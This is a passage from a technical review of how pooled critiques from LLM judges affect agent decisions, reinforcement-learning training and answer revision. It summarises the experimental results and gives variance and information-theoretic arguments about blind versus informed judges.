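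Shared blind spots also limit the value of checking the same work repeatedly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that the faults that survive several checks are mostly those the checker is prone to miss, so the remaining faults are harder to catch after each check. For example, a judge might never notice one kind of fault, which makes up a tenth of all faults, and miss each of the others 10% of the time. One check would leave 19% of the faults. Three checks would leave 0.7% if they were independent, but with this judge they would leave 10.1%, nearly all of the kind it never notices.

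## Steering a model or agent with pooled feedback

Pooled feedback is worth producing only if it improves the work of the model or agent that uses it. When Davari and colleagues merged critiques of a prompt, accuracy rose by a few points. Other researchers have used written feedback to choose an agent's moves, to train a model's weights and to revise answers over several rounds. The results depend heavily on what information the judge has.

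### Replacing an average with a summary

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and a value function estimates how much reward it can expect from its current situation onwards. One way to estimate this is to run the agent from that situation K times, with each run called a rollout, and average the total rewards. An average of −12 might show that the situation is bad, but not what makes it bad.

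Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, keep this procedure but replace the numbers with words. The value of a situation becomes a written evaluation, such as "turning right leads to a dead end, so the agent will have to come back". A summarising model, G₁, replaces the average:

- in numbers, V(s) ≈ (1/K) Σ (total reward in rollout k)
- in words, V(s) ≈ G₁(rollout 1, …, rollout K)

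A cheaper version looks only a few steps ahead. In numbers, it adds the reward r for those steps to the estimated value of the situation s′ they lead to, and averages the results. In words, another model call, G₂, replaces the addition. It combines a description d of what happened with a written evaluation of where it led:

- in numbers, V(s) ≈ (1/K) Σ [rₖ + γV(s′ₖ)], where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight
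- in words, V(s) ≈ G₁(G₂(d₁, V(s′₁)), …, G₂(d_K, V(s′_K)))

A final call, G₁, reads the evaluations of the possible actions and picks one. Like the aggregator that merges critiques, G₁ may not weigh its inputs equally. It could base its choice on one vividly described failure and ignore seven rollouts that went well.

Feng and colleagues tested the short-range version on two text mazes. At every step, GPT-4o-mini received a description of its position, its earlier moves, the nearby walls and the goal. For each direction, the program ran K trials of random moves, each lasting one or three steps. GPT-4o-mini evaluated where these led, merged the evaluations and chose a move. The table shows the mean reward from 30 starting positions with three random seeds each. Values closer to zero are better.

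| Method | Double T maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly | −27.29 ± 4.43 | −27.05 ± 5.27 |
| Evaluate the moves without rollouts | −18.33 ± 6.11 | −33.57 ± 14.41 |
| 1 rollout of 3 steps | −17.85 ± 3.68 | −20.85 ± 7.59 |
| 4 rollouts of 1 step | −17.48 ± 4.53 | −12.65 ± 4.72 |
| 4 rollouts of 3 steps | −12.74 ± 4.47 | −15.09 ± 4.44 |
| 6 rollouts of 3 steps | −12.15 ± 2.96 | −15.44 ± 4.97 |
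| 8 rollouts of 3 steps | −11.19 ± 2.86 | −12.23 ± 4.49 |

With three steps of look-ahead, going from one rollout to eight raised the mean reward by 6.7 points in one maze and 8.6 in the other. Most of the gain came from the first four rollouts. The margins of error are wide, and in the Medium maze six rollouts did slightly worse than four. In that maze, four rollouts of a single step did almost as well as eight rollouts of three steps, so the number of rollouts was not the only factor.

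Feedback without evidence may hurt performance. In the second row, GPT-4o-mini did worse in the Medium maze when it wrote evaluations without evidence than when it simply chose a move, although the margin of error is very wide.

Feng and colleagues also trained models to play tic-tac-toe with the long-range version. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters merged the records of complete games, and two smaller models learned to choose moves and to write evaluations. The win rate against an opponent that moved at random rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. They compared summaries of 1, 5 and 10 games and report that training was more stable with more games, but the only evidence is how the learning curves look.

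### Repeated events and repeated opinions

These results don't carry over directly to repeated critiques of one piece of work. Suppose an agent in a maze turns right at a junction, and one rollout ends at a wall while another reaches the goal. Merging the two gives the aggregator a new fact about the maze. Ten critiques of the first rollout would all describe the same wall, differing only in wording and in what the judge paid attention to.

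If the feedback were numerical, its variance would have one part due to luck in the rollout, V_rollout, and another due to the judge's noise, V_judge. The two ways of collecting K critiques would then leave

- (V_rollout + V_judge)/K with one critique of each of K rollouts,
- V_rollout + V_judge/K with K critiques of one rollout.

If both variances are 4 and K is 8, the first is 1 and the second is 4.5. The same limit applies to repeated critiques of one batch of examples.

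Repeating the critique can still make sense when rollouts are expensive. If a rollout costs c_rollout and a critique costs c_judge, the variance for a given budget is lowest when each rollout gets about

√[(c_rollout × V_judge) / (c_judge × V_rollout)]

critiques. With equal variances, a rollout that costs 16 times as much as a critique should get four. A few steps in a text maze cost about as much as a critique or less, so one is enough. A long web search or a slow set of software tests might justify several. Since text has no variance in this sense, the formula is only a rough guide.

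### Pooling critiques during training

GRPO, a common way to train models on problems with checkable answers, samples a group of answers to the same question and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that scored above the group's average. If every answer fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. Two methods from 2026 use pooled written feedback to help the model learn from such questions.

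*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, a method that puts all the failed answers to a question into one prompt, along with a critique of each, and asks the model for new answers. If the original group had no successes, one successful new answer replaces a failed one, and the model trains on the altered group. GOLF joins the critiques end to end without summarising them.

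Removing the pooling, so that the model revised a single answer using only the critique of that answer, lowered scores by 12.2% on open-ended tasks, 6.6% on maths and 2.0% on following instructions. Removing the critiques but keeping all the failed answers lowered them by 18.9%, 4.9% and 3.6%. On maths, seeing the other attempts therefore helped slightly more than reading the critiques, even though the critic had the correct answers. The first test removed the extra attempts and the extra critiques together, so it can't show what several critiques of one answer would add.

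GOLF also beat Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques of single answers, by 9.3 points on average with a Llama model on open-ended tasks and by 2.3 with a Qwen model. Nearly half of the Llama gap comes from one of the six scores. The two methods also differ in ways other than pooling.

The other method, *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), does summarise. The model tries each question eight times. If all eight attempts fail, a second model writes feedback on smaller groups of these attempts and merges it into one note about the main mistake and how to fix it. The first model then tries eight more times with the note inserted into its reasoning, and gets one further round if these attempts also fail.

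A program checks every new answer, and the weights change only if at least one is right, which limits the harm bad feedback can do. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests for a model trained with feedback of varying quality. GRPO, with no written feedback, reached 61.2%.

| Model that wrote the feedback | MulFeRL | Three other methods that use feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.3% | 57.9–58.4% |
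| An untrained copy of the model itself | 65.6% | 59.7–61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.8% | 60.8–62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 61.5–63.7% |

With the weakest feedback, the other three methods scored about three points below GRPO, so training on poor critiques was worse than training on none. MulFeRL scored about the same as GRPO. Its check on answers is a likely reason for the difference, though MulFeRL differs from the other methods in several ways. Li and colleagues' main ablations remove other parts of the method but not the merging, so the contribution of pooling is unknown here too.

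Other recent work tries to improve each critique instead of pooling several. The critic's prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) allows only one or two suggestions, in a fixed format and based on the official score, to keep critiques consistent from one attempt to the next. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains the critic based on how well the agent does after receiving its advice. This can reduce bias as well as noise, because training penalises the critic for advice that regularly leads to failure, whereas pooling would treat the same advice as a consensus.

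In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) train the model to interpret critiques, using the known outcomes of its attempts. This method beat GRPO on science and coding problems but not on maths. They suspect that imprecise critiques of a strict derivation can reinforce wrong steps.

### Feedback from a judge that cannot see the requirements

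Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that once a system acts on a judge's reports, the judge becomes a regulator, a device that keeps something within bounds. They borrow a distinction from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Some regulators sense only the result, like a thermostat that reacts when the room is already cold. Others also sense the cause, such as an open window. Ashby held that regulators that sense only the result can never regulate perfectly.

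A judge that sees only the finished answer can miss the same error every time, and pooling its critiques won't reveal it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. The judge read this answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong each time, so any vote would have approved it. When the judge could see the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price per square foot.

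Kumar and colleagues measured the damage with IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two models answered the instructions, and each then revised its own answers once. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both a "blind" judge, which saw only the answer, and an "informed" judge, which also saw the instruction. In a control condition, the models were told only to revise. The table covers 1,664 constraints in 1,080 answers.

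| Feedback | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 90 | 331 | −14.5 points |
| None, just "revise" | 98 | 56 | +2.5 points |
| Informed judge | 128 | 64 | +3.8 points |
| The program's list of failed constraints | about 111 | 13 | +5.9 points |

The blind judge's reports barely changed how many constraints the model fixed, but made it break six times as many. In 185 of the 331 cases where it broke a constraint, the judge had wrongly reported that constraint as unmet. In the other 146, the model broke a constraint while changing something else.

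These reports were already pooled. The judge read every answer three times, and the report included any defect the judge noted in at least one reading. A majority vote might have done less damage, but it would still have kept the judge's habitual mistakes.

Further rounds made the results worse. On a subset of 300 answers, the pass rate under the blind judge fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. Under the informed judge, it rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2.

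One objection is that most real judges can at least see the user's request. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried a judge that saw the request with all the constraints removed, as if the developer had given those constraints in separate instructions. The pass rate fell by 8.0 points, and by 8.0 and 8.4 points in two repeats of the experiment.

They also tried another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two other kinds of task. For factual questions, the blind judge saw the question but not the source material. For maths, it saw the solution but not the problem. The table shows the change in percentage points after one round, with 300 answers for each kind of task.

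| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, blind | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemini, informed | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Haiku, blind | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Haiku, informed | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| None, just "revise" | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |

Blind feedback lowered the score in all six cases, although the two falls on maths could be due to chance. Informed feedback helped on every task with Haiku but not with Gemini. On maths, telling the model to revise without giving a reason did the most harm, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. So whether bad feedback is worse than none depends on what the model does when it gets no feedback.

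### One sample or three

The three-round test also comes closest to directly comparing one reading with several. The pass rate ended at about 92.6% with three readings per round from the informed judge and at 87.4% with one, which is below the 89.9% that the models reached when simply told to revise.

The five-point gap in favour of pooling may come partly from the form of the judges' reports. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions beforehand, and one prediction appears to be about how this single-reading judge compares with a three-reading judge that reported only the identifiers of failed constraints. After the first round of that comparison, the single-reading judge had gained 2.7 points and the three-reading judge 0.6. The five-point gap is also based on one run with 300 answers.

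If the gap is real, filtering out rare complaints doesn't explain it, because the pooled report kept every complaint. A variant that did filter, acting only on defects found in both the free-text report and the list of identifiers, ended at 89.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that pooling can help by adding points as well as removing them.

### Why more samples cannot supply missing information

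In the house example, the system could answer that the passages don't give the cost whether or not they do. A judge given only the answer receives the same input in both cases, so its critiques have the same probabilities in both. This holds for any number of critiques and for anything an aggregator makes from them. Whatever verdict the pooled critiques reach will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

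Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let W be the source material, Y the answer, C₁ to C_K the blind judge's critiques and D the directive. If I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B, then

I(D; W) ≤ I(C₁, …, C_K; W) ≤ I(Y; W).

The directive can't contain more information about the source than the answer does. A judge may have learned in training what building work usually costs, which can help it guess, but every sample draws on the same knowledge.

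A better judge doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues had three models check 1,100 claims and measured their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but scored far lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

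Showing the judge even some of an instruction's constraints made its feedback much more useful. One round of feedback lowered the pass rate by 12.0 points when the judge saw none of the constraints, but raised it by 4.2 points when the judge saw a random 63% of them and by 4.8 points when it saw them all. A developer with a limited budget is therefore likely to gain far more from adding the missing information to the judge's prompt than from paying for extra samples.

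### Whether better judgments lead to better revisions

A judge can be accurate and still give unhelpful feedback. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested this on maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. A model wrote an answer and revised it nine times using a judge's critiques, and the judge then picked the best of the ten versions. Zhou and colleagues divided that version's performance by that of the model's default answer, and by that of the judge's pick from ten answers written without critiques. Their score is the smaller ratio, so it exceeds 1 only if revision beats both alternatives.

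None of the six judges managed this. Their scores ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, so it would have been better to skip the critiques. SFR-Judge 70B, one of the best judges at picking answers, scored only 0.951, while Themis 8B, the worst at picking, scored highest at 0.996. This doesn't show that better judges write worse critiques, because each judge's revisions are compared with its own picks, and better picks are harder to improve on. The judges were also small or medium-sized models that would count as weak today.

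*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a newer study, had better results with revision. The judge read the marking criteria for each question and chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight. It then wrote its advice without access to the criteria. A single revision raised the average score in all eight settings tested, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Advice from Qwen3-30B-A3B always led to larger gains than advice from GPT-OSS-20B. The judge had seen the criteria used in the final grading, so it was an informed judge in Kumar and colleagues' sense. This may explain much of the difference from the 2025 results.

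In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts were less accurate when it gave scores from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false, but models trained on the scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because true-or-false verdicts produce many ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

Averaging repeated true-or-false verdicts would break some ties too, since five verdicts can give six different averages. This would help only if the judge returns "true" more often for better answers. Otherwise, the model would learn from score differences unrelated to answer quality.

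Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation for why accurate judges can steer a model badly. In their experiments, feedback tended to help more when fewer of its complaints were false. On maths problems, only about 20% of the informed Gemini judge's complaints were right, and its feedback fixed 23 solutions but broke 29. A judge can find every fault by complaining about everything, but a model that acts on all those complaints will damage a lot of good work. Kumar and colleagues proposed this explanation after their original prediction failed, and they describe it as consistent with the results, not as confirmed.

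### Wandering and drift

In a feedback loop, noise can push the work in different directions from one round to the next, while bias pushes it the same way every time. Pooling can reduce the changes of direction caused by noise, but if the feedback is biased, pooling makes the work move more steadily in the wrong direction.

Suppose the ideal length for a summary is 200 words. Each round, the judge suggests a length, and the model moves a fraction g of the way towards it. If the judge's suggestions average a words with variance σ², and the model follows the mean of K suggestions, the length will eventually hover around a with variance

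gσ² / [(2 − g)K].

With g = 0.5 and σ = 40, if the judge is right on average (a = 200), the length varies around 200 words. Its standard deviation is about 23 words with one suggestion per round and 8 with nine, so pooling clearly helps. If the judge prefers 260 words, the length settles around 260 in both cases. It occasionally drifts back towards 200 with one suggestion per round, but almost never with nine.

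Smaller steps also reduce wandering. With g = 0.1 and one suggestion per round, the standard deviation is about 9 words, nearly as low as with nine suggestions and half steps. The loop takes longer to settle, but each round needs only one critique. Smaller steps don't remove drift, though. When Kumar and colleagues' models acted only on the blind judge's most serious complaint, the pass rate still fell by 3.8 points in one round, instead of 10.1.

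Training also reduces wandering because each weight update reflects many tasks. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories out of 100, and its repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging nine gradings would reduce this to about 1.5. But the training set had 500 story prompts, so much of the noise would cancel across stories anyway, while a bias towards one style would push every update in the same direction.

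A falling average can come from noise as well as from a biased judge, because random changes to mostly correct work also make it worse, as the maths solutions showed. To find the cause, a developer can run the loop with one critique per round and again with several, and check the results against something outside the loop, such as a program or a set of known answers. More critiques should slow a decline caused by noise, but will make little difference to one caused by bias.

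Kumar and colleagues didn't vary the number of readings for the blind judge, so some of the damage it did may have come from noise. But their blind and informed judges used the same model and number of readings, and differed only in whether they saw the instruction. After one round on the 300 answers, that difference alone accounted for a gap of nearly 17 points.
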